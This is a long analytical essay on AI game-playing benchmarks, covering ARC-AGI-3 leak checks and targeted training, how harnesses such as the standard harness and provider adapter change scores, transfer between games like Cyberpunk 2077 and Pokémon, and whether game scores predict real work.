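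ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. Developers can train on the public games, so those scores are more likely to be inflated. If the gap between the two sets of scores narrows because the semi-private scores rise, the semi-private games may have leaked.

This check has two weaknesses in ARC-AGI-3. First, ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder, as the paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier and the testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the paper, since it scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but that is only one model. Second, the gap between the two scores disappears when a model scores close to 100% on both sets, whether or not anything has leaked.

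High scores on the public games alone are very weak evidence of an agent's ability. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. The software company Agno lists several 100% scores in its *arc agi arcade*, all from runs in which the agent started with some knowledge of the games, and warns that they don't apply to the private games.

The fully private games offer better protection. ARC Prize requires competition entries to run without internet access, so they can't send the games anywhere. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest, announced on 4 December, with a score of 72.56%. Its entry is open source and can run offline.

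Because a system that had no contact with the private games solved most of them, it is more believable that the much larger commercial models could solve the semi-private games without a leak. A leak may still have happened, but it isn't needed to explain most of the commercial models' success.

### Practice on similar games

When ARC Prize announced a prize during the competition, it wrote that "these games can't be memorized" because of its hidden set. That is true as long as the set stays hidden, but secrecy doesn't prevent targeted training, in which a developer trains a model on similar games.

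ARC Prize believes that this happened to its first two benchmarks, even though it kept the test puzzles private. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for these benchmarks. The developer asks the model to invent and solve new puzzles of the same kind, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. The hidden puzzles will then closely resemble some that the model has practised on, so it has much less to work out during the test.

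This worked on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 because the public and private puzzles were similar and a program could check any answer. ARC Prize's evidence that the leading models had been trained on such material includes Gemini's use of the ARC colour code without being told about it. The companies may not have done this deliberately, since ARC puzzles are popular and a company that collects large numbers of reasoning problems could end up with many of them.

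Competitors have used similar methods openly. The NVARC team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with artificially generated puzzles and a small model that kept training during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* gives the winning score as 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One year later, according to Faisal, the best entry reached 91.25%. Specialised systems can evidently improve quickly on hidden puzzles when the format stays the same.

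ARC Prize distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. *Task-specific* overfitting means preparing for particular games, and hidden games prevent it. *Domain-specific* overfitting means preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training on imitations or by writing suitable strategies into the harness. ARC Prize tries to exclude both kinds from its official leaderboard, which is supposed to measure how models handle problems that nobody specifically prepared them for.

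Making the private games unlike the public ones only partly protects against the second kind. All 135 games share the same grid, controls and design rules, which ARC Prize has published along with the software that runs the games. A developer could have a model write thousands of games in this format and reward it for finishing them in few actions. The model might learn to try each key once at the start, treat the first level as a tutorial, and expect later levels to combine earlier ideas. These habits would save actions in a hidden game even though they wouldn't reveal its rules.

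A model that becomes good at unfamiliar grid games through such practice has learned something real, much as a person does by playing many puzzle games, so the practice isn't cheating in the way that copying the answers would be. But the model's score would show only that it can learn a new game of a type it has practised. The comparison with people would also no longer be fair, because the human testers typically tried about nine games in a session, while the model would have practised on thousands.

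### Did developers prepare for ARC-AGI-3?

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the models behind the 2026 scores were trained on similar games. ARC Prize can read a model's moves and notes, but not its training data. ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't discuss such training, and neither does OpenAI's July article on GPT-5.6 Sol, which deals with the harness.

As one indirect safeguard, it tests commercial services only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers needs models that are useful for more than benchmarks. This rule may discourage a company from building a model that is good only at benchmarks. But it gives companies much less reason to leave imitation games out of a very large and varied training set, where those games might even improve other skills.

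Targeted training could explain how fast scores rose, but so could rapid general progress and better harnesses. The scores from early 2026 are the least likely to reflect targeted training, because the full benchmark had only just come out, although developers had been able to see three preview games since July 2025. Those scores were also the lowest, but this doesn't show that targeted training caused the later improvement, since the models also changed in many other ways.

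Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Skill at the older puzzles evidently isn't enough for the new games. Sonnet may have had more training as an agent, a better harness or more practice on similar games, but the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

Astra's notes don't settle the question either. They suggest that it worked out the rules during play, which is strong evidence that it wasn't recalling particular solutions. But a model that had practised on thousands of imitation games would also have to work out the rules of each new one, and it might have developed its compact notation during that practice.

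The competition entries are easier to judge because their makers have to publish them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In each game, its agents test possible rules with short sequences of actions. They record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that remain available after the context window fills up. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. That score isn't directly comparable with Tufa's final score of 72.56%.

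Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, and the system has no separately trained method of exploring, although one of the selected entries switched to weights from reinforcement learning after six hours. Frieder attributes the results to many design and training choices working together. The results are good evidence that a carefully built system can learn hidden games during the test. But Frieder knew the benchmark's format and built the system for it, so the agent was not facing an unexpected kind of problem.

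If companies released the training records of their commercial models, the records would show whether the models had practiced with the ARC-AGI-3 format. Without the records, an evaluator could test the same models on new games with a different display, controls and design rules, and announce the format only after the test. People new to the games would also have to play them, to show whether they were harder than the old ones. If a model that scores close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 did much worse than people on the new games, practice with the old format would be a likely reason.

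ARC Prize's policy is to release a new version of its benchmark about once a year, partly because each test exposes the older games further. A new version in the same format will replace any leaked games but will still reward models that have practised on imitations. ARC Prize is considering a larger change for its next benchmark, which may test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

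## The same model with different harnesses

A new game makes a remembered walkthrough useless, but the harness, the software around the model, can still do part of the playing. To measure how much, an evaluator keeps the model and the game fixed and changes only the harness. ARC Prize did this with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, and the score went from 62.7% to 99.9%. The same method can show which ability an agent lacks. If a model fails a puzzle when given a screenshot but solves it when given a list of coordinates, its planning is good enough but it has trouble seeing the board.

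### What a harness can take over

Karten and colleagues describe game-playing systems by five features: how the system represents the game's state, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets, and any extra training of the model. All but the extra training are part of the harness. The table lists the common aids, roughly in order from thin harnesses to thick ones.

| Aid | What the agent no longer has to do | Does it bring in knowledge of the game? |
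|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | – | no |
| Notes the agent writes | keep everything in its context | no, unless they come from an earlier run |
| Position and other facts from game memory | read the screen | sometimes |
| Map and path-finder | remember places and plan walks | only if the map shows unexplored areas |
| Second model as critic | notice its own mistakes | if the critic knows the game |
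| Menu of options | think of possible actions | usually |
| Written guide | find out where to go and what to do | yes |

An agent that gets only screenshots keeps no memory between calls, so even Hu's very thin Pokémon harness added notes. An engineer has to choose which facts from game memory to pass on, and some may be invisible to a human player. The library that the Gemini 4 agents used in Minecraft, for example, reported blocks behind solid rock. A path-finder that uses only explored tiles saves the agent a lot of work without revealing anything new. One that searches the whole map also shows the agent which unexplored roads lead somewhere.

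A long game is supposed to test, among other things, whether an agent can detect that it is walking in circles, and a critic can do this for the agent. If the critic is a stronger model than the player, it can also contribute reasoning that the player isn't capable of. A menu of actions similarly supplies some of the engineer's reasoning, because an engineer who offers the agent "talk to the guard" and "go to the shop" has already worked out what is worth doing there.

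A written guide has much the same effect as contamination, except that the engineer supplies the knowledge during the test. It is easier to deal with than contamination from training, because anyone who has the harness's code can read the guide and delete it. The amount of code is a poor measure of how much knowledge a harness adds. A path-finder can run to hundreds of lines without containing anything about a particular game, but a single sentence saying that the guards of Saffron City are thirsty would give away a puzzle.

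### Seeing and remembering

*lmgame-Bench* has a harness with two parts that an evaluator can switch on and off. One replaces the picture with a text description, which for board games comes directly from the game's data. The other keeps a record of recent positions and moves, and adds short lessons about which moves to avoid. *lmgame-Bench* tests the parts separately on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and on 2048, with three runs per condition. The models date from early 2025 or earlier.

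| Game | Model | No aids | Memory | Board as text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Sokoban | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2048 | o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| 2048 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| 2048 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
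| 2048 | GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

In Sokoban, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored four to six times higher when given the board as text. They could evidently plan several pushes ahead, and their low scores from screenshots were mostly due to trouble reading the picture. GPT-4o scored zero in every condition, so it had trouble with more than reading the picture.

Memory helped GPT-4o most in 2048. However, o3, the strongest model in the study, wrote the lessons for every player, so GPT-4o's improvement may come partly from o3's advice. The researchers could have tested this by having each model write its own lessons. Even with both aids, GPT-4o scored only 106.7, while random moves score about 100.

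Across all six games, about 60% of runs without the harness beat random play, compared with 87% with it. *lmgame-Bench* treats this as the main reason to use a harness, because a benchmark on which most models look random can't rank them. In the matching game Candy Crush, where random play scores 117, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 126 without the harness and 484 with it. The argument for a harness is a good one when the models being tested play poorly, but the ranking then shows which model makes the best use of the harness, and that may not be the model that would play best without it.

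### From no progress to the first gym

The difference was larger in the opening of Pokémon Emerald. Karten and colleagues report that models from late 2025 completed effectively none of the route without a harness. They wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in conversations.

The researchers also tried Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which AI companies make for software development. These programs handle long programming jobs well, but in Pokémon the agents often misjudged their progress and then pursued the wrong goal. The same models succeeded in the researchers' own harness, which has a path-finder and a coordinating agent. The coordinating agent keeps a plan of the route and calls on separate helpers for battles, gym puzzles, self-criticism and checking whether a goal has been met.

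Karten and colleagues conclude that models can't make any progress without a harness. That was true of the models they tested, but newer ones need much less help. Fable 5 won the first badge in FireRed with Hu's two simple tools. The Emerald comparison also can't show which aid mattered most, because the harnesses differ in nearly every way. Some of the aids were specific to the game. A helper for gym puzzles, for example, builds in the engineer's knowledge that gyms contain puzzles.

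A later project, Karten's *Continual Harness*, leaves more of this engineering to the model. The system starts with no memories and no hand-made tools. As it plays, the model stores what it learns, writes reusable skills, creates helpers and revises its instructions. In Pokémon Red and Emerald, the system reached the early and middle milestones about as efficiently as the hand-made harness did. The comparison didn't cover the late-game puzzles. If the result also holds for those, much of what engineers used to build by hand could count as part of the model's own ability.

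### A finished game for $1.65

The harness used in a September 2026 run of Pokémon Red is at the thick end of the range. Christian Mathiesen, who works at the software company Frigade, had a model called Jev play the game with a guide to the story, a path-finder that handled the walking, and a menu of sensible options at each decision. According to Downing, Jev is not a language model, and it finished the game in under a week by picking from these menus. It made 16,150 decisions for $1.65, or about a hundredth of a cent each.

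Claude Opus 5 also advised Jev when it got stuck. The $1.65 probably covers only Jev's own decisions, because that amount would not have paid for much help from a model that large.

Mathiesen writes on the run's web page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". Frigade sells an assistant that guides people through software, so Mathiesen has a commercial reason to credit the guide, but his description fits the set-up. The guide gave Jev its next goal, the path-finder got it there, and the menu limited the ways it could go wrong, which left Jev with a long series of small choices.

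The run shows that a cheap system can finish a long game once people have done the exploring for it. It is very weak evidence that Jev could find its own way through an unfamiliar one. To measure how much Jev contributed, Mathiesen could run a control that keeps the guide, the path-finder and the menus but replaces Jev with a program that picks options at random. If the random player also won several badges, that would mean the harness accounted for most of the progress in that part of the game.

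### Harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3

The unfamiliar grid games of ARC-AGI-3 have no published guides, but an engineer can still build a harness around their format. ARC Prize hired researchers to write harnesses for three of the public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

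The picture format and the controls were the same in the successful tr87 run, so neither had kept Opus 4.6 from playing. *ARC-AGI-3* also concludes that a harness built for known games doesn't carry over to unknown ones. The example is weaker evidence for this, because the harness apparently worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three target games. The failure may also have had more to do with bp35 than with the harness, because most of the human testers failed to finish that game too.

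The Duke harness lets the model write and run Python programs as it plays. Faisal says a similar harness was a winning entry in ARC Prize's competition, which uses hidden games. The approach therefore has some value beyond the public games, though it helps much more in some games than in others.

Other harnesses have nearly reached the maximum on the public set. One called Schema reportedly scored about 99%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a design based on a harness called PRO-LONG, which keeps the full history in a log outside the model's context. The agent looks up only the parts it needs. It wrote 734 small programs across the 25 games. Strands Agents reports that PRO-LONG used a sixth to a quarter as many tokens as Schema and another specialised harness did for similar scores.

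Such figures can show that one harness is cheaper than another, but not how either would do on new games, because anyone can study the 25 public ones. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a case in which the help was disclosed. GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels and wrote manuals for the games, and the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using those manuals. Gemini therefore had much less to discover than a newcomer would.

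ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results like these separately from the official scores. Continual Harness's June 2026 entry scored 20.5% at a cost of $774, and a July entry from another group scored 78.4% for $1,040. The developers report these scores themselves, and the gap can't be attributed to the harnesses alone unless both entries used the same model.

ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, with a sandbox where it could run its own code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to solve mazes, then added one for fighting and one for predicting the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. But Astra had to understand the maze to write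 its path-finder, while Jev did not, because its harness supplied one.

### What Astra lost between turns

ARC Prize's two official tests of Astra differ in what the model keeps from one turn to the next. The *standard harness* carries forward the model's visible reply but drops its hidden reasoning, so Astra has to work out a rule again if it didn't write it down. The *provider adapter* uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the hidden reasoning between requests and to compact long histories.

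The two headline scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The full results allow a comparison at equal effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness (thousands of dollars) | Cost, provider adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
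| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

The adapter added about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. It also cost less at every setting. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took well under a third of the time. In the standard harness, the model probably spent much of the extra work reconstructing what it had already figured out.

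More reasoning effort generally raised scores a great deal in the standard harness, but Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with hidden reasoning turned off reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness preserves. ARC Prize normally runs each test once, so chance may also account for some of the difference.

Astra's near-perfect score took both a stronger model than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and a harness that kept the model's reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. But the title overstates the harness's role. The adapter contains no rules, maps or strategies for ARC-AGI-3, and the reasoning it preserves is the model's own. GPT-5.6 Sol also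 gained much less from the same kind of features, scoring 38.3%.

### Which harness is fair?

The dispute began before Astra came out, when Claude Opus 5 overtook GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness. OpenAI objected that the test had handicapped its model, and published the 38.3% result, obtained with two settings changed.

One setting kept Sol's reasoning between actions. The other used compaction instead of rolling truncation, in which the harness drops the oldest history when the context fills up. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, truncation makes the model lose its earlier observations and actions. It also leaves the context nearly full for much of the game, which can make the model perform slightly worse. With compaction, Sol retained more of what it had learned about each game and scored higher with fewer output tokens.

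The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores probably come from different games. Opus 5's score is from the semi-private set. Sol's score "tripled" to 38.3%, which fits its earlier 13.3% on the public games much better than its 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The result is good evidence that the settings helped Sol, but poor evidence that Sol had overtaken Opus 5.

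OpenAI argues more broadly that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical set-up. Customers who use Sol through OpenAI's current interface can have its reasoning kept, so a test that discards the reasoning measures a set-up few of them would choose. People also remember why they made their last move. In that respect the adapter resembles the human testers more closely than the standard harness does, although no person has a word-for-word record of their thoughts.

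ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every model the same information through the same minimal interface, with no help in selecting what to write down. Differences in score then can't come from one company's better software for managing context. ARC Prize also wants to measure general intelligence, and expects a truly general system to cope under these conditions.

The same interface can suit some models better than others. In single runs of Ace Attorney in *lmgame-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro led o1 by 8 points to 3 without the harness, but o1 led by 16 to 7 with it. Some of that difference may be luck, but a shared harness can change which model scores higher. Even a minimal interface doesn't guarantee equal conditions. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company's model may use its own tools behind the interface, where testers can't see them.

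The Decoder reports that ARC Prize's François Chollet, responding to OpenAI, rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies may make a comparison less equal, but finds this acceptable if the tester clearly reports the settings and the cost.

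This is a sensible line for contamination, because it excludes guides and hand-written strategies while letting a model keep its own thoughts. It is harder to apply to tools. A code interpreter is a general tool that customers use every day, but a model can use one to write a search program that no human tester had. Outsiders also can't easily check what a feature was developed for. A company might build compaction for office work and then adjust it until its model's ARC-AGI-3 score went up.

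The line between model and harness will also move as companies build more of the harness into their models. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will end up in models, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. Users first prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, and OpenAI later built this into o1.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, clearly labeled. The standard score is more useful for comparing models on equal, minimal terms, and the adapter score is closer to what a customer would get. Ranking first on both is stronger evidence that a model is the better player than ranking first on only one. But few evaluators can afford to check this thoroughly. The twelve Astra results in the table cover only one model and cost about $359,000 in total.

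## Whether skill at games carries over to other games and to work

Even with a fair harness, a high score measures only how well an agent plays the games in the test. People often draw broader conclusions from it, and each of those needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the agent | What it must not have practised on | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| It can play other levels of the same game | the test levels | levels that differ in more than their appearance |
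| It can play other games | the test games and their close relatives | people new to the games, for comparison |
| It can do long tasks outside games | the test tasks | judges who know the work, and scores for many models |

### New levels of the same game

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) gives an example of a test within one game. A language model receives the rules of a game and has to produce one small neural network that can play it, including on new levels and layouts. The test levels are every second level, counting back from the last, so in a game with eight levels they are 8, 6, 4 and 2.

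The last level, level 8, is probably the best test of whether the skill extends to something new, because no practice level comes after it. Much of what level 4 contains may appear in level 3 or level 5, the practice levels on either side of it.

The main test uses 20 private games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The study reports results for the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games separately because the language models may already know them. It does not test games whose rules the model never received, and leaves those to future work, so even a perfect result would not show that the system can learn a new game.

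### Lumine 2 and its 134 games

To test transfer between games, researchers train an agent on many games and then have it play others. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that learned from more than 10,000 hours of play in 134 games. It watches the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse in real time. According to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agent's developers built it on a small open model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters.

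The agent finished the main story of the role-playing game Cyberpunk 2077 in less than the 27.3 hours an average player needs. Zou says that three of the games below were not in the training data and implies that the others were.

| Game | Reported result | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk 2077 | main story in 23.7 hours | apparently |
| Marvel's Spider-Man 2 | main story in about 23 hours | apparently |
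| Genshin Impact | one region's story in 14.3 hours | apparently |
| World of Warcraft | level 31 in 21 hours | apparently |
| Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 | main story | no |
| Honkai: Star Rail | hours of progress | no |
| Phantom Blade Zero | hours of progress | no |

The best-known result is therefore not evidence of transfer. If the developers divided the hours of training recordings evenly, each game would get about 75 hours, enough for almost three playthroughs of Cyberpunk 2077. The agent could have learned much of the route from those recordings.

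Phantom Liberty adds a new story and a new district to Cyberpunk 2077, but keeps the controls, menus and combat. Finishing it is impressive because it is long, but is more like playing new levels than learning a new game. The expansion came out in 2023, so Alibaba's model may have learned about its plot from text, even though the agent had no recordings of it.

Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero are better tests of transfer, but the reported results are weaker. Faisal counts 14 unseen games among the 35 evaluated and points out that the developers give no success rates or retry counts for individual games. "Hours of progress" is also hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the same small model trained on a single game or a person who has never played.

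In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on recordings of many games, then trained it further on games it had not seen. In the best case, it succeeded at 52% more tasks, in relative terms, than an agent trained on the new game from scratch. For example, if the agent trained from scratch completed 30% of its tasks, a 52% gain would raise that to about 46%. This is good evidence that experience of other games helps an agent learn a new one, but the comparison doesn't measure how well the agent would play a new game without practice.

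In Zou's analysis of Lumine 2's failures, controlling the character is no longer the main difficulty, and the recurring failures involve memory and learning during play. This suggests that control skills carry over more readily. Moving and fighting are similar in many games, so an agent can practise them in one and use them in another. But each new game has its own facts to remember and rules to work out, and doing so is a large part of what long games are supposed to test.

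### Where one game ends and another begins

If an evaluator separates training games from test games by title alone, some test games will be nearly the same as training games. *ZETA* (2026) describes an agent that played 20 hours of the main story of Grand Theft Auto V and then showed "promising cross-game generalization" to Grand Theft Auto VI. The sequel was new, so guides to it were unlikely to be in the training data, but both games consist largely of driving, shooting and missions with marked destinations.

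A stricter method groups games into families and puts each family entirely in either the training set or the test set. A family includes the original game, its sequels, remakes and expansions, and fan-made games built from it. Under this rule, Phantom Liberty could not be a test game for an agent trained on Cyberpunk 2077.

Genres are harder to separate. The first *Lumine* paper (2025) trained an agent in Genshin Impact and then tested it in Wuthering Waves and Honkai: Star Rail without further training. Wuthering Waves has a different developer from Genshin but very similar exploration and combat. Star Rail comes from Genshin's own studio and has similar menus, but its combat is turn-based. Either game could count as more similar to Genshin, depending on which skill the evaluator wants to measure.

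Since no single boundary between similar and different games is right, an evaluator could report separate results for expansions, sequels, other games of the same genre, and games of other genres. If scores fell with each less similar group, the agent would probably be relying on resemblance to the original game. The evaluator should assign games to these groups before running the agent. Otherwise, the evaluator might be tempted to call a game "different" only after the agent had done well at it.

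Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which follows instructions in three-dimensional games, was an early example of an agent tested both on new tasks in games it had trained on and on tasks in games it had not. The two new games were ASKA, about a Viking settlement, and a research version of Minecraft. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent did better than its predecessor in both kinds of test, and suggests that its ability in the new games was approaching that of a person playing them for the first time.

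SIMA 2 had not practised Minecraft, but it is built on Gemini, whose training data almost certainly covered the game in detail, so the game may still have been familiar from text. ASKA is the cleaner test because people have written much less about it. Comparing SIMA 2 with its predecessor also doesn't isolate the effect of practice on many games, because SIMA 2 gained Gemini's general knowledge as well.

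Google DeepMind (2025) tested SIMA 2 in worlds newly generated by Genie 3, a model that creates playable environments, so nobody could have written a guide to them. The tests measured whether the agent could orient itself and follow instructions. Playing through a whole story like Cyberpunk 2077's demands much more.

### Uneven skills and portable tools

A model that plays one game well may play another badly, even when both are simple. *Apprentice* (2026) tested general-purpose models on nine small games. The large open model Qwen3.5-397B succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at a matching puzzle, but only 18.1% of attempts across all nine games. If that figure is a plain average, its success rate in the other eight averaged about 9%. No general-purpose model exceeded 5% in either of two fast games that require precise timing.

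The system the study is named after learned from programs that already played well, and it reached 90% and 82.5% in those two games. Models can evidently learn the missing skill, but they had not acquired it from their other training.

Harnesses can also transfer well or badly. *AutoPILOT* (2026) presents a harness in which the model writes small programs to control the game during play. The paper tests it on 170 tasks in 34 browser games outside its own benchmark and compares it with another harness, VISTA, using GPT-6.1 Sol in both.

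| Harness | Game paused while the model thinks | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 84.1% | 42.9% |
| AutoPILOT | 82.9% | 80.0% |

AutoPILOT's advantage in real time carried over to the new games because it came from a general method, in which a program can keep reacting while the model thinks about what to do next. *LiveCraft* (2026), a benchmark of open-world tasks, reports, however, that automation built for one family of tasks lost most of its advantage on another.

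Four systems attempted the 29 tasks in the smaller version of the LiveCraft benchmark using only screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse, while the world kept running. None solved any of the tasks, and the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 17.0.

### Do game scores predict other scores?

Whether skill at games carries over to work is harder to test, because few researchers have measured the same models on both long games and real jobs. Researchers often correlate game scores with other benchmarks instead, as Karten and colleagues did with their Pokémon battles.

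The average correlation of 0.45 means that a straight-line relationship with one score can account for about 20% of the variation in the other (0.45 squared). With only 16 models, a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.77. The highest correlation with any one benchmark was also 0.77, so chance could explain much of the difference between benchmarks. The analysis covers only short battles, not the longer Emerald race.

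Even a strong correlation with work might reflect only that better models tend to do better at everything. To find out whether a game adds information, an evaluator can calculate a *partial correlation*, which removes the part that ordinary benchmarks already explain:

r = (r_gw − r_gb × r_wb) / √((1 − r_gb²)(1 − r_wb²))

Suppose a game score correlates 0.6 with a work score and 0.7 with an ordinary benchmark score, and the benchmark score correlates 0.8 with the work score. With these invented figures, the partial correlation between game and work, controlling for the benchmark, is only 0.09. The game would look like a good predictor of work on its own, but it would add almost nothing to a prediction based on the benchmark.

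A training experiment can show more than a correlation, because the researchers decide what the model practises. lmgame-Bench reports that a model trained on a single game improved at unseen games and at planning tasks outside the benchmark. This is direct evidence that some skill can carry over, although short planning tasks are still very different from a day's work.

Faldor and colleagues instead argue from similarity, comparing their Minecraft run to complex software engineering, which also requires long-horizon coding and coordination between agents. The comparison is stronger for their run than for most games, because the agents played by writing and debugging thousands of programs. But in Minecraft, agents find out almost immediately whether a program worked, and they lose very little if it kills them.

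### Full marks in games, no pass at work

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. That month, Epoch AI published a test of six models, including Astra, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

The tasks come from a project that *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) introduced in October. They include designing graphics and planning research projects, and require a model to gather context and use tools much as an employee would. Epoch graded the results by hand.

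On Epoch's work, Astra averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On ARC-AGI-3, Fable scored about two points lower than Astra, so anyone who had used that test to choose a model for Epoch's work would have chosen the weaker one. But two models are far too few to establish a pattern, and ARC-AGI-3 can hardly distinguish between these two because both score close to 100% on it.

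The contrast between full marks and no passes exaggerates the gap, because the two tests use different human baselines. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline comes from members of the public who had never played the games, while Epoch's comes from people who do these tasks regularly. Someone on their first day at Epoch might not meet that standard either, and an expert at grid games might easily beat the ARC-AGI-3 baseline.

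In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent in a game doesn't have to judge its own work this way, because the next level opens only when it has solved the current one. Hong and colleagues give a related reason for the gap between benchmarks and work: benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade.

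Other evidence about work is more favourable to Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. It led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

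Astra therefore comes first on one work test but well behind Fable on another. No game score could predict both results, so anyone who claims that games predict performance at work has to specify which kind of work. Epoch is in a good position to test such a claim because it runs models on both the board game Earthborne Rangers and its own tasks.

### Persistence or planning?

One objection to using long role-playing games as tests is that the player can hardly lose. A player who loses a battle in Pokémon is sent back to heal, keeps all their Pokémon, and can try again with a stronger team. Blocked roads keep the player from wandering too far ahead, and characters explain where to go next. An agent that keeps trying may therefore finish without planning well.

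Retries without penalty can hide how often an agent fails. Suppose a game has ten obstacles, and an agent has the same chance of passing each one on every attempt.

| Chance of passing an obstacle | Average attempts to finish, with free retries | Chance of finishing if one failure ends the game |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 11 | 35% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% |

All three agents finish if they can retry without penalty, and the worst needs only twice as many attempts as the best. But when failure is permanent, the worst almost never finishes, while the best usually does.

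Lumine 2's run is the best support for the objection. The agent's memory holds the last 24 seconds in detail and a few minutes in outline, yet it finished a story lasting almost a day. It could do this because Cyberpunk 2077 displays the current objective and marks the destination on a map, so the agent can find where to go next without remembering the last mission. Pokémon Red has no such display, so an agent has to keep its goal in its notes.

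Persistence was not enough in the older Pokémon runs, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept retrying at Mt. Moon and Opus 4.6 kept retrying in Victory Road, but neither finished the game. Retrying helps only if the agent has some chance of doing the right thing, and those agents kept misreading the same places. So finishing Pokémon shows more than persistence, though it doesn't show that the agent planned efficiently.

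Games with permanent failure are a stricter test. When a character dies in NetHack, the player has to start again in a new dungeon. The best models in BALROG made less than 2% progress in NetHack, but they date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. GPT-5.6 Sol's win in Slay the Spire 2 is more recent evidence against the objection, because death ends a run in that game too. However, a run is much shorter than a Pokémon game, and one win is not enough to estimate a success rate.

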